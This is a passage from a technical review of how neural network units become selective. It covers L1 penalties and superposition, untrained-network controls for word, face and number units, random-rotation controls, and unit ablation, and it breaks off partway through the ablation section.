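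However, an L1 penalty can also leave two unrelated features on one unit. Lecomte et al. show this in networks that compress and reconstruct features, with at least as many hidden units as features and only one feature active at a time. If L is the length of a feature's pattern and λ is the strength of the penalty, each weight w in the pattern changes roughly as

growth of |w| = (1 − L²)|w| − λ

If L² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As L approaches 1, the first term gets smaller and fewer weights can keep growing, until only one unit represents the feature. This is usually the unit with the largest initial random weight for that feature.

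Two features can have the same winning unit. With m units, the chance of this for any pair is 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the stronger one displaces the other. If the signs are opposite, the unit can output 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, and a ReLU in the output layer removes the negative values. The network then makes no error, so training has no reason to separate the features. For n features, the expected number of mixed units is about

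n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

With 256 features, this is about 64 mixed units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Trained networks followed this trend closely. Noise in the activations can have the same effect as the penalty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that Lecomte et al. established the mechanism in simplified models and observed it in trained ones.

The calculation depends on the two features never being active together. If they were, the unit's activation would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the network would miss both. Training on co-active items should therefore favour separating accidental overlaps, which is the direction Bowers predicted. An experiment could test this by varying how often items occur together while keeping each item's frequency fixed, as suggested earlier for memory experiments.

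Jermyn and colleagues compared L1 penalties with their negative starting biases. A weak penalty left more mixed units, and a strong one made the network worse at its task. A network with negative biases and no penalty had about as many monosemantic units as the best network with a penalty, and a lower loss. The penalty changes which solutions are best, while the biases only change which solution training reaches. Dropout also changes which solutions are best, because it makes those that depend on a single copy of a feature worse. At a rate of 90%, it quadrupled the number of local codes.

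### Learning without backpropagation

Changing only the learning rule is harder. The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains each layer to have high activity for real examples and low activity for false ones, such as an image with the wrong label. No error signal travels back through the layers. But networks trained this way differ from an ordinary classifier in their training goal as well as their learning rule. Separating the effects of the two requires a third group of networks, trained with backpropagation on the forward-forward goal.

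In the position paper *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, Garagnani (2024) argues that networks trained by backpropagation generally can't keep several separately learned items active and distinct, whereas networks modelled on the brain can. The brain-like networks use Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. According to Garagnani, these networks develop cell assemblies, which are strongly connected groups of units that switch on and off together. Different assemblies share few units, so most units in an assembly are selective for its item, even though no item depends on a single unit.

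Garagnani requires that a network combine items that never appeared together in its training. He points out that Bowers's and Martin's networks don't meet this condition because they trained on lists. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani (2022), in *Standard feedforward neural networks with backprop cannot support cognitive superposition*, tested this condition with a network trained to link five inputs to five output patterns. They presented two inputs at once, which should have produced both output patterns together. The network failed every time, and on average it turned on only 38% of the output units it should have.

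Vanegdom and colleagues attribute the failure to distributed codes and a "greedy" learning algorithm, but a distributed code isn't enough to cause it. Their input patterns didn't overlap, so a linear network without biases, given two at once, would produce the sum of the outputs it had learned for each. Applying a threshold to that sum would give the right answer, however distributed the hidden code was. Nonlinear units and biases can stop the outputs from adding in this way, and training on one input at a time doesn't penalise a network when that happens.

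Garagnani also argues that a blend of two distributed patterns is ambiguous because infinitely many pairs of patterns could add up to it. But a network can often distinguish the patterns it has learned, as the earlier example with graded activations showed. His comparison can't isolate the effect of the learning rule, since he credits the brain-like networks' success to their realistic connections as well as to Hebbian learning. Training the same architecture with each rule would separate these explanations.

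### Comparing learning rules fairly

Optimisers need different learning rates, so giving them all the same one would put some at a disadvantage. Park tuned each optimiser's learning rate for accuracy, but that doesn't make the optimisers comparable in selectivity. In Park's networks, selectivity peaked at a learning rate slightly above the one that gave the highest accuracy. If that peak is narrow, a small tuning error could change which of two optimisers gives higher selectivity.

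A better experiment would give every optimiser the same number of tuning runs, with learning rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over a range wide enough that the best rate isn't at either end. It would choose the rate on separate validation data, then measure selectivity on new seeds. It would also report selectivity at the neighbouring learning rates, so readers can see whether selectivity differs more between optimisers than between learning rates.

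To compare the optimisers at the same loss, as well as after the same number of updates, we need a target that all of them reach. In Kaul and colleagues' experiment, SGD without momentum had a perplexity of 33.4 after eight times as many steps, so a fair target perplexity could be no lower than that.

Comparing Adam with a rotated version of Adam avoids most of these problems. The two should learn at similar speeds, so any difference in selectivity would be easier to attribute to the choice of axes. The experiment could use a ReLU hidden layer like those in the earlier studies, score its units with B-sel and max-info, and include a linear layer as a positive control. If rotated Adam greatly reduced the number of selective units in the ReLU layer, rescaling each weight separately would be a training pressure in its own right. If it changed only the linear layer, the activation function would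 be the more likely reason features line up with single units.

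## Would the selective units be there without training?

Even with random weights, a network's units respond more strongly to some inputs than to others, so a few may meet a criterion for selectivity before training. To count them, the experimenter uses an untrained control, which is the same network with random starting weights, and scores its units in the usual way. Subtracting this count from the trained network's count gives a first estimate of how many selective units training added.

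### What has to match

The two networks need the same architecture, test inputs, measure and threshold. Their starting weights must also come from the same distribution, because larger weights alone can push a unit over a threshold. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives an input of 0.4 for one word and 0.2 for the runner-up. Its activations are 0.60 and 0.55, so its B-sel is 0.05. With weights three times as large, the inputs are 1.2 and 0.6, the activations are 0.77 and 0.65, and B-sel is 0.12. The unit now passes a threshold of 0.1, although it ranks the words as before.

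Weights often grow during training, so there is more than one reasonable control. One is a copy of the network saved before its first update, which lets the experimenter follow individual units through training. But if the weights have since tripled, some of the extra selective units in the trained network may come from the size of the weights alone. Another control shuffles the trained weights, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) did this with AlexNet in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*.

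### Seventy-two untrained recall networks

After failing to reproduce the selective units of Bowers's recall networks, Martin scored 72 untrained simple recurrent networks, each with 200 hidden units. He used three ways of drawing the starting weights with both vocabularies and all four list lengths, and made three networks for each combination. As before, a word unit has a B-sel above 0.1 for a word, and a letter unit has a B-sel above 0 for a letter.

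The table gives the average number of units per list position with the 30-word vocabulary, across all list lengths.

| Starting weights | Word units, untrained | Word units, trained | Letter units, untrained | Letter units, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (bell curve, SD about 0.17) | 14.0 | 17.7 | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| Large (evenly spread from −1 to 1) | 38.8 | 43.1 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| Small (evenly spread over a narrow range) | 0.6 | 0 | 26.7 | 24.3 |

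The starting weights affected the number of word units far more than training did. Switching from the first kind of weights to the second added about 25, while training added about four. The trained networks in the last row were LSTMs, so that row is not a like-for-like comparison. One untrained unit had a B-sel of 0.498 for a word, just short of the 0.5 that Bowers's group required for a localist unit. No word unit in Martin's trained networks scored above 0.47.

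The effect of vocabulary size was also there before training. With 300 words, untrained networks averaged 2.1 word units with large weights, compared with 38.8 with 30 words. Martin concludes that the demands of the task can't explain this difference, since an untrained network isn't solving the task.

Even units that preferred the same word at every position appeared without training. With lists of three words and large weights, untrained networks had 23 of them on average and trained ones had about 18. This isn't very surprising, because a unit receives the same input from a word wherever it occurs in the list, and only the activity left over from earlier words differs.

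Martin's control weakens the original 2014 result much less. None of his untrained networks had a unit with selectivity above 0.5, whereas Bowers's networks had many after training on long lists. With 300 words, the highest B-sel for a letter in any untrained network was 0.01. Random starting weights can therefore explain most of the selective units in Martin's trained networks, but not those in Bowers's.

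### What longer lists add

The untrained networks also allow a better test of list length. With 30 words and large starting weights, networks trained on lists of seven had 44.94 word units, and those trained on single words had 40.40. This looks like an effect of 4.54 units. But the untrained networks differed too, so the relevant quantity is the difference between two differences:

seven words: 44.94 − 40.38 = 4.56 units added by training

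one word: 40.40 − 35.33 = 5.07 units added by training

effect of longer lists: 4.56 − 5.07 = −0.51 units

The apparent effect disappears once we subtract the selective units that were there before training. However, each trained average comes from five networks and each untrained average from three. If units pass the threshold independently, the standard error of the −0.51 is between 4 and 6 units, depending on how similar a unit's scores are at different list positions. An effect of several units in either direction would fit these results.

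The same subtraction for Martin's other simple recurrent networks gives a less tidy picture. The table shows how many word units training added.

| Vocabulary | Starting weights | 1 word | 3 words | 5 words | 7 words | Seven minus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Small | 1.07 | 2.95 | 2.51 | 8.13 | 7.06 |
| 30 | Large | 5.07 | 1.33 | 6.01 | 4.56 | −0.51 |
| 300 | Small | 0 | −0.37 | 0.24 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
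| 300 | Large | −0.27 | 1.20 | −0.57 | 5.90 | 6.17 |

Three of the four comparisons favour Bowers's prediction. The last is the least likely to be noise, because with counts this low the standard error should be under 2.

But Martin scored trained networks only on items they recalled correctly, while he scored untrained networks on every item. With 30 words this makes no difference, because the trained networks recalled every list. With 300 words and lists of seven, they made mistakes on most lists, although they got most of the individual words right. Leaving out the errors tends to raise B-sel, and would raise it most in the condition where the increase appears. Scoring the untrained networks on the same items would remove this problem. So far there is some evidence that the longest lists add a few word units at a low threshold, but none that they add units like those reported in 2014.

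### Why chance gives 27 letter units instead of three

Martin also calculated how often a letter unit should occur by chance. With 30 words, each letter occurs in three of them. If a unit's activations put the words in a random order, the probability that the three highest or the three lowest all contain a given letter is

3/30 × 2/29 × 1/28 × 2 = 0.00049

He took this to mean that about one unit in 2,000 would be a letter unit. But a unit can be selective for any of the 30 letters, which raises the probability to about 0.015. That predicts three letter units in a layer of 200, while his untrained networks had 25 to 27.

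The remaining gap arises because a unit's activations don't rank the words in a random order. A unit's input is the sum of contributions from the letters of the word. Suppose that, for one unit, the letter b happens to contribute 3, while every other letter contributes between −0.5 and 0.5. A word with b then gives an input between 2 and 4, and a word without b gives at most 1.5. All three words with b therefore rank above all the others, and the unit counts as a letter unit.

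The overlap in Martin's input code strengthens this effect. "Ban" and "bop" share five of their nine active input units, so the inputs they produce correlate at 5/9, or 0.56, across randomly weighted units.

This also explains why the number of letter units hardly depends on the starting weights. For a single word, multiplying all the incoming weights by a constant scales the gaps between activations without changing their order. Letter units have a threshold of zero, so they need only the right order. Word units need a gap of 0.1, so their number rises steeply with the size of the weights.

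With 300 words, a unit is selective for a letter only if all 30 words containing that letter activate it more than the other 270 do, and some of those 270 will contain two other letters with large contributions. Untrained networks had almost no letter units in this condition. A calculation that assumes random order gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹ for a given letter, which is also too low, but the error doesn't matter here. Measuring untrained networks is generally a safer way to estimate the chance rate than counting permutations, because the measurement accounts for the similarity between inputs.

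### Face units in an untrained image network

The best-known selective units in untrained networks respond to faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit in the last convolutional layer counted as a face unit if it responded significantly more to faces than to the other images (P < 0.001). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the layer's 43,264 units met this criterion (standard deviation 63).

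About 43 units would pass a single test at that level by chance, so chance alone can't account for 250. The units also responded more to new sets of faces than to other objects, and less to scrambled faces than to intact ones. A follow-up, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2022), reports that units in an untrained AlexNet that are selective for various objects stay selective when the viewpoint changes.

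However, the criterion is lenient. With 200 faces and 200 other images, a rank-based test reaches P < 0.001 when a random face activates the unit more than a random other image about 60% of the time. Calling a unit that passes this test a face detector would be an overstatement. Baek and colleagues showed that a classifier could detect faces from these units, but they had to train the classifier. It also worked with units selective for the other objects.

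They found about the same number of face units when they varied the spread of the starting weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value. This is weaker support than it seems. In a network of ReLU units whose biases start at zero, rescaling all the weights rescales all the activations without changing their order, apart from any normalisation steps, so a rank-based test should give the same result at every scale.

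The comparison with monkeys is also mixed. The artificial units and monkey neurons didn't differ significantly on an index of face selectivity in one test (P = 0.08), but they did in a test that compares the whole distributions (P = 0.0002).

Untrained networks had selective units for 39 of 1,000 ImageNet classes, as well as for faces. Classes whose images produced similar activity tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59). So at least part of the link Martin found between uniform classes and selective units can exist before any learning.

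### Number units and a test that gets stricter

Other researchers have looked for units that respond to the number of objects in an image, such as a unit that is most active for six dots whatever their size or spacing. Nasr et al. (2019) reported that such units emerge in a network trained only to recognise objects. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. In this untrained network, 12.8% of units in the last convolutional layer met the same criterion for number units, compared with 9.6% in the trained network. Units can evidently pass this test without the network learning to recognise objects.

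Zhang and Wu go further and argue that the units are an artefact of using too few images. The original test used 16 numbers of dots, three styles of image and seven images of each combination, or 336 images in total. When Zhang and Wu used 20 images of each combination, the share of number units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. The share also fell sharply in the untrained network.

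The drop is real, but "too few images" is an incomplete explanation. To count as a number unit, a unit had to show a significant effect of number (p < 0.01) and no significant effect of image style or of the two in combination (p > 0.01). A unit that responds to nothing would pass with a probability of about

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098

That is about 1% of units at any sample size, so noise alone would produce neither 12.8% with few images nor zero with many. More probably, most of these units respond to number and also slightly to style. The effect of style is detectable only with many images, and detecting it disqualifies the unit, so adding data makes it harder for a unit to qualify under this criterion.

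Zhang and Wu trained one network to recognise numbers of dots, and it serves as a positive control. In that network, 68.4% of units met the criterion, and about 60% still did with 100 images per combination, so the criterion doesn't inevitably reject every unit when the sample is large. Training on number produced units whose responses depended much less on the style of the image, at least for images like those in training. The network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% on dots larger and smaller than those it had seen.

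Kim et al. (2021) were more positive about number units in untrained networks, treating them as a possible origin of the number sense seen in young animals. They attributed the units to a mixture of inputs that rise and inputs that fall as the number of dots increases. Suppose one input to a unit is 0, 6, 8 and 9 for 1, 10, 20 and 30 dots, and another is 9, 7, 4 and 0. The sums are 9, 13, 12 and 9, so the unit prefers 10 dots, although neither input does. Random connections will produce some units like this.

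Untrained number units still differ from trained ones in ways that comparing only their percentages would miss. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) reports that number units in an untrained network mostly prefer the lowest or highest numbers, and a third of them prefer an empty image. The number units in a network trained on objects covered the middle of the range better, and their average responses varied less.

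### Random language models

The same control has caused problems for newer methods that look for interpretable features instead of single units. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on three versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters: trained models, models saved before any training, and trained models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

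To score a feature, a language model writes an explanation of the texts that activate it, then uses that explanation to judge whether the words marked in a text match the feature's activity. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features per autoencoder. Features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a further control, which gave each word a new random code every time it occurred.

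Random weights can preserve structure that is already in the text. If a word's vector is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where z lists the features and D gives their directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the features' directions but not which features are active, so a sparse autoencoder may still be able to recover them. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks made even unstructured inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

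A different measure did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words:

entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of the activity that falls on each word or word piece. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way, which suggests that their features mostly detected particular words. High selectivity for a word was thus more typical of the random networks.

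The results also depended on the type of random network. On several measures, random models with weights as large as the trained model's resembled it more closely than models saved before training did. The autoencoder was always trained, so these results concern features that a second network extracts, whereas Martin and Baek and colleagues scored the original units directly.

### The same number of units, but not the same units

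Training can change which units are selective even if the number of selective units stays the same. In Martin's networks with large weights and a small vocabulary, about 40 of 200 units were word units before training and about 45 were afterwards. If training had reassigned selectivity at random, about 40 × 45/200 = 9 units would be word units both times by chance. Martin used separate networks for the control, so we can't determine from his counts whether the true overlap is closer to 9 or 40.

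Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, tracked individual units in a network that had learned to recognise objects as they trained it to report the number of dots in an image, from one to nine. Accuracy rose from 13.1%, close to chance, to 99.6%. Of the top-layer units that responded selectively to number at the start, only 2.9% kept their preferred number, 17% switched to a different number, and 80% stopped being selective. Removing the units that kept their preference didn't reduce accuracy. The starting network had already been trained on objects, so this doesn't directly show what happens to selective units in untrained networks, but it does show that counting selective units before and after training can miss large changes in which units are selective and what they prefer.

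Training can also reduce the number of selective units while making the remaining ones more selective. The networks that Baek and colleagues trained on ImageNet with added faces had fewer face units than untrained networks. But those units scored higher on the selectivity index, and a classifier using them detected faces better. Training on images without recognisable faces lowered both the index and the classifier's accuracy.

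A training pressure could also explain why a unit that was selective before training stays selective. An untrained network's output weights are random, so a unit that happens to respond to "ban" doesn't help the network recall "ban". Training could connect the unit to the right output and preserve its selectivity because that selectivity helps with the task, while training on another task might erase it. To test this, an experimenter could make two copies of each starting network, train one on single words and the other on lists, and compare how many of the original word units stay selective.

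## Are the units special, or would any rotated axis look as selective?

An untrained control can show that training raised a layer's selectivity scores, but not that single units are responsible for the rise. Training might separate the classes so well that almost any direction through the layer's activations distinguishes them, including those of single units. The random-rotation control tests this by measuring the selectivity of the same activations along new axes.

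### How the control works

A layer of n units gives n activations for each test input, so each input is a point in a space with one axis per unit. The control has five steps:

1. Record the activation of every unit for every test input.
2. Draw a random orthogonal matrix Q, an n × n table of numbers whose rows all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. One way is to fill the table with random numbers from a bell curve and then adjust the rows one by one until they meet these conditions.
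3. Multiply each input's activations by Q. Each resulting number is a weighted sum of all the units' activations, and the experimenter treats it as the activation of an imaginary unit.
4. Score these imaginary units with the same measure and threshold as the real ones.
5. Repeat with many random matrices and compare the real layer's result with the distribution.

Each rotation contributes one result to that distribution, such as a mean score or a count of selective axes. If the real layer's result is higher than those of all R rotations, the p-value is 1/(R + 1), which is 0.09 for 10 rotations and 0.001 for 999. More rotations make the baseline for one network more exact, but they can't replace more seeds.

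Rotation changes the axes and nothing else about the arrangement of the points. If two inputs have activations x and y, the squared distance between them after rotation is

(Qx − Qy)ᵀ(Qx − Qy) = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = (x − y)ᵀ(x − y)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged. Linear readouts survive for the same reason. If the next layer multiplies x by its weights W, it could multiply the rotated activations by WQᵀ and get the same answer, since WQᵀQx = Wx. A drop in selectivity after rotation therefore can't come from lost information.

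### Four classes and a Hadamard rotation

Suppose four hidden units code four classes one-hot. A 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix whose entries are all 0.5 or −0.5 rotates this code as follows.

| Class | Activations of units 1 to 4 | Values on rotated axes 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 |

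Every unit has a B-sel of 1 before the rotation. Afterwards, the first axis gives all four classes the same value, and each of the other axes splits them into two pairs. No axis singles out a class, so the best B-sel on every axis is 0. But the distance between any two classes is still √2, and a readout that takes half the sum of the values on all the axes still gives 1 for A and 0 for the other three classes.

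Other measures behave differently. Max-info falls from 1 to 0 on the first axis but only to 0.67 on the other axes, where a threshold that includes A still excludes two of the other three classes. The class selectivity index is no longer meaningful, because rotated values can be negative. On the second axis, the mean is 0.5 for A and −0.17 for the other classes, which gives an index of 0.67/0.33 = 2, above the intended maximum of 1.

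The Hadamard matrix also mixes the units unusually evenly. With a random rotation of the same code, the best B-sel on an axis averages about 0.39, but this falls to about 0.02 with 200 classes and 200 units. The baseline depends on the layer's width and the number of classes, so an experimenter has to measure it separately in every condition.

### From "no distinction" to 80% fewer detectors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an early version of this comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found the held-out images that most strongly activated single units in a network trained on MNIST, then did the same for random directions, each a weighted sum of all the units. The top images for a given unit or direction had something in common, such as a rounded stroke in the same part of the digit. They got similar results with AlexNet on photographs. They concluded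 that there is "no distinction" between individual units and random combinations, and that the space of activations carries the meaning.

However, they judged the images by eye and didn't count how many units or directions passed. They also looked only at the images with the highest activations, which has the same weakness as precision.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had learned to recognise scenes. Before and after the rotation, they counted the distinct concepts that matched at least one unit by their overlap criterion. That number fell by 80%. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, the rotation should have changed which concepts matched a unit but not how many.

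They also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers of the rotation matrix Q. Q⁰ leaves the axes unchanged, Q¹ is the full rotation, and powers in between turn the axes part of the way. The number of concepts declined as the rotation increased, which makes it less likely that a single unusual matrix produced the result.

An extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeats the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of concepts fell in both. The paper also tests whether a network can use rotated activations. The researchers froze the lower layers of a scene network, then reinitialised and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones, so the rotation hardly affected what the upper layers could learn.

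The extended version also suggests that Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference because a few striking images can make a mediocre direction look selective. One rotated axis seemed to detect heads, and its top images looked highly consistent, but its overlap with heads over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best real unit.

The 80% figure may exaggerate the difference between the axes. Counting distinct concepts ignores duplicates, so if many rotated axes detect the same few concepts, the count falls further than the number of detectors does. The overlap criterion is also lenient, as the bus detectors showed. The result is still good evidence that the units of this trained layer match concepts better than random axes do. It doesn't show that training caused the match, because the researchers rotated only trained networks.

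Bau and colleagues also used the rotation to interpret the effect of batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations separately during training. It greatly reduced the number of concepts with a detector, while accuracy stayed at about 50%. They suspect that it lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. That explanation is uncertain, because the rescaling itself depends on the unit axes. If it is right, the missing detectors should still exist along other directions, which an experimenter could search for in networks trained with and without batch normalisation.

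### Axes that different networks share

Another test of whether the units are special is whether separately trained networks develop similar ones. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, call an axis privileged if the system favours it over other axes that would carry the same information. They report that axes were consistent between people, between image networks or sound networks with different architectures and learning goals, and between brains and networks processing the same sense. They also report that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to downstream neurons.

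de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the same method to 12 language models. For every unit in a target system, the method finds the unit in the model whose responses correlate with it most strongly on one set of sentences, then measures that correlation on other sentences. The researchers rotated the model and repeated the procedure. They also searched for the best possible rotation, which gives an upper limit.

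| Target | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses to sentences, experiment 2 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses to sentences, experiment 3 | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. The original axes did better than rotated ones in all 12 comparisons between models, and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. They also better matched linguistic features, including grammatical correctness and how pleasant a word's meaning is. But the best rotation matched the linguistic features and other models' units much better than the original axes did.

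Units can be more interpretable than random axes and still be far from the best ones, which helps reconcile the rotation results with theories of feature superposition. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features only up to a linear transformation, which gives no reason for features to line up with units. They cite their own earlier work, which found linear combinations of units more interpretable on average than single units. This doesn't contradict Bau and colleagues, who used random combinations, because a method that looks for interpretable combinations can find better axes than the units even if most combinations are worse.

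Two networks can share axes without having selective units. For example, both could develop a unit that responds to dogs, bicycles and the colour red, and the matching method would count this as agreement. An experiment on selectivity therefore has to combine the rotation with a measure of selectivity.

### Why an untrained layer can pass

A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the unit axes differ from all others before training begins. Every unit's activations have a floor at zero and a tail on one side. A rotated axis mixes many units, and sums of many roughly independent numbers tend towards a symmetrical bell curve. A drop in selectivity after rotation is therefore not enough to show that training lined the features up with the units.

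An untrained layer of 200 ReLU units shows how large the effect can be. Each of 30 words has its own input unit, so a hidden unit's total input for a word is one random starting weight. Suppose these weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The highest of 30 such numbers exceeds the second highest by 0.43 on average. Both are almost certainly positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them, and the unit's best B-sel averages 0.43. But the ReLU sets about half of the other numbers to zero, which reduces the standard deviation of the unit's activations to 0.58. A rotated axis has the same standard deviation without the long tail, so its best B-sel averages 0.58 × 0.43 = 0.25. Even though the network has learned nothing, its units score 1.7 times as high as the rotated axes.

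The choice of measure also affects this comparison. If the experimenter also counts axes that are selective by being off, a rotated axis can have an outlier at either end, and the higher of its two scores averages about 0.37. The ReLU unit gains nothing, because about half of its words tie at zero, its lowest possible value.

Rotation can also make a layer look more selective. Sigmoid units with very large weights output almost exactly 0 or 1. If such a unit responds to half the words, those words nearly tie at the top, so its B-sel is close to 0. A rotated axis spreads the words out and leaves a gap. The Hadamard example read from right to left is an extreme case. Units that fail the control may therefore still be part of an orderly code, but not one with a unit for each word.

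### Moving the axes of the activation function

Rotating a trained network can't show why its units are special. A more direct test is to change which axes the activation function acts on and then train the network.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) used small networks that compress and reconstruct images, and applied tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, along directions that seldom coincided with the unit axes. To find where the activations clustered, he swept a cone through the space and measured the share of activations inside it at each angle. In one network with 24 units, the cone reached about 26 degrees from its centre.

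After training, the activations clustered around the directions along which tanh acted, or directly opposite them, and not around the unit axes. The untrained network showed no such clustering. Bird left out the activation function just before the layer he measured, so tanh could not have squeezed the activations towards its axes directly. He also avoided adaptive optimisers, normalisation and penalties, which might have favoured particular axes.

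This is strong evidence that an activation function can influence where training puts a network's features, at least in small networks. Clustering isn't selectivity for a class, but Bird also examined subsets of images with a shared meaning and reports examples of "grandmother neurons". *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) continues this work by comparing activation functions that differ mainly in their symmetry, including whether their effect depends on direction.

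Networks may also benefit from particular axes. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks to classify small images from CIFAR-10 while pushing one layer's axes towards or away from those of a reference network. In every layer they tested, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away (p < 0.0001, with 20 networks per layer). The difference was larger in deeper layers.

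They take this as support for the idea that privileged axes help because activation functions act on single units. But their alignment score also reflects how the whole population of units represents the images, so pushing a layer away from the reference may damage more than its axes. A useful control would push some networks towards a rotated copy of the reference. The copy has the same geometry, so any remaining loss of accuracy would have to come from the axes.

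### Crossing rotation with training

An experimenter has to rotate the network both before and after training to separate the effects of the architecture from those of training. The useful measure is the axis advantage, the score of the real units minus the average score of the rotated axes. There are four main outcomes.

| Axis advantage before training | Axis advantage after training | Interpretation |
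|---|---|---|
| None | None | The units are not special. Any selectivity belongs to the layer as a whole and appears along most axes. |
| Present | About the same | The activation function or the starting weights favour the units, and training adds nothing. |
| None | Present | Training lines features up with the units. |
| Present | Smaller or none | Training spreads features over several units or saturates their activations. |

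Results can combine the second and third outcomes, with some advantage at the start and more later. De Varda and colleagues measured how well pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds matched, at five model sizes and 29 points in training. Before training, the original axes matched better than rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.13). By the end, the advantage was 0.014, and it had grown in all five sizes (p = 0.01). Most of the growth came late in training, so a comparison that stopped early would have missed it.

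These measurements come from the residual stream, where no activation function acts on individual coordinates. This may explain why the advantage started so close to zero. A ReLU layer could start with a large advantage, so this result doesn't justify skipping the untrained comparison there.

If the units' advantage over rotated axes appears during training, it could come from the task, the activation function, or Adam's separate rescaling of each weight. A test of one pressure therefore needs the rotation in every condition, with the optimiser and activation function held fixed. The counts of selective axes below are invented, for a recall experiment in which every network starts from the same random weights and is tested on the same single words.

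| | Untrained | Trained on single words | Trained on lists of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real units | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Rotated axes (average) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Axis advantage | 8 | 10 | 20 |

Longer lists add 12 selective units to the original layer and two selective axes to the rotated layer. The increase in the rotated layer suggests that the words have become slightly easier to separate in general. The effect specific to the units is 20 − 10 = 10. If both rows had risen by 12, longer lists would have made the whole layer more selective without favouring its units. If only the rotated row had risen, the words would have become easier to separate along mixed directions, or the real units might already have been at the measure's ceiling.

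Both conditions share the untrained column, so it cancels out of this comparison. When the factor changes the network or the test, as layer width or the number of classes does, each condition has its own starting advantage, which the experimenter has to subtract before comparing the conditions.

Whether a small change is a rise or a fall can also depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Between the untrained network and the one trained on single words, the axis advantage rises from 8 to 10, but the ratio of real units to rotated axes falls from 2.33 to 2.25. This does not establish that training on single words favours the units. In the network trained on lists of seven, both measures are higher, with an axis advantage of 20 and a ratio of 3.

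## Does the network depend on its selective units?

Rotating a layer can show that training favours its units as axes, but not that the network uses them. If a pressure produces selective units because they solve a problem, the trained network should rely on them. Removing a unit selective for the letter K should then make the network worse at words with a K. Discouraging selectivity during training should reduce performance most where the pressure is strongest.

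### Ways to remove a unit

Ablation fixes a unit's activation at one value, usually zero or the unit's mean activation, so that it no longer depends on the input. Suppose an "on" unit outputs 1 for members of class A, which make up 10% of the inputs, and 0 for everything else. An "off" unit does the opposite. The table shows how much each kind of ablation changes their activations.

| Unit | Fixed at zero: class A | Fixed at zero: the rest | Fixed at the mean: class A | Fixed at the mean: the rest |
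|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | −1 | 0 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Off | 0 | −1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

Fixing the off unit at zero disturbs every class except A, while fixing it at its mean mostly disturbs A. The chosen value can therefore change which classes seem to depend on a unit.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared fixing units at zero with fixing them at their mean. Fixing them at their mean did more damage in networks trained on CIFAR-10. This may be because ReLU units often output zero, so later layers have learned to work with that value.

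Removing one unit at a time can miss units that back each other up. Suppose three units in a layer of 200 all signal the letter K, and the network needs only one of them. Removing any one would have no effect, but removing all three would make the network fail on every word with a K.

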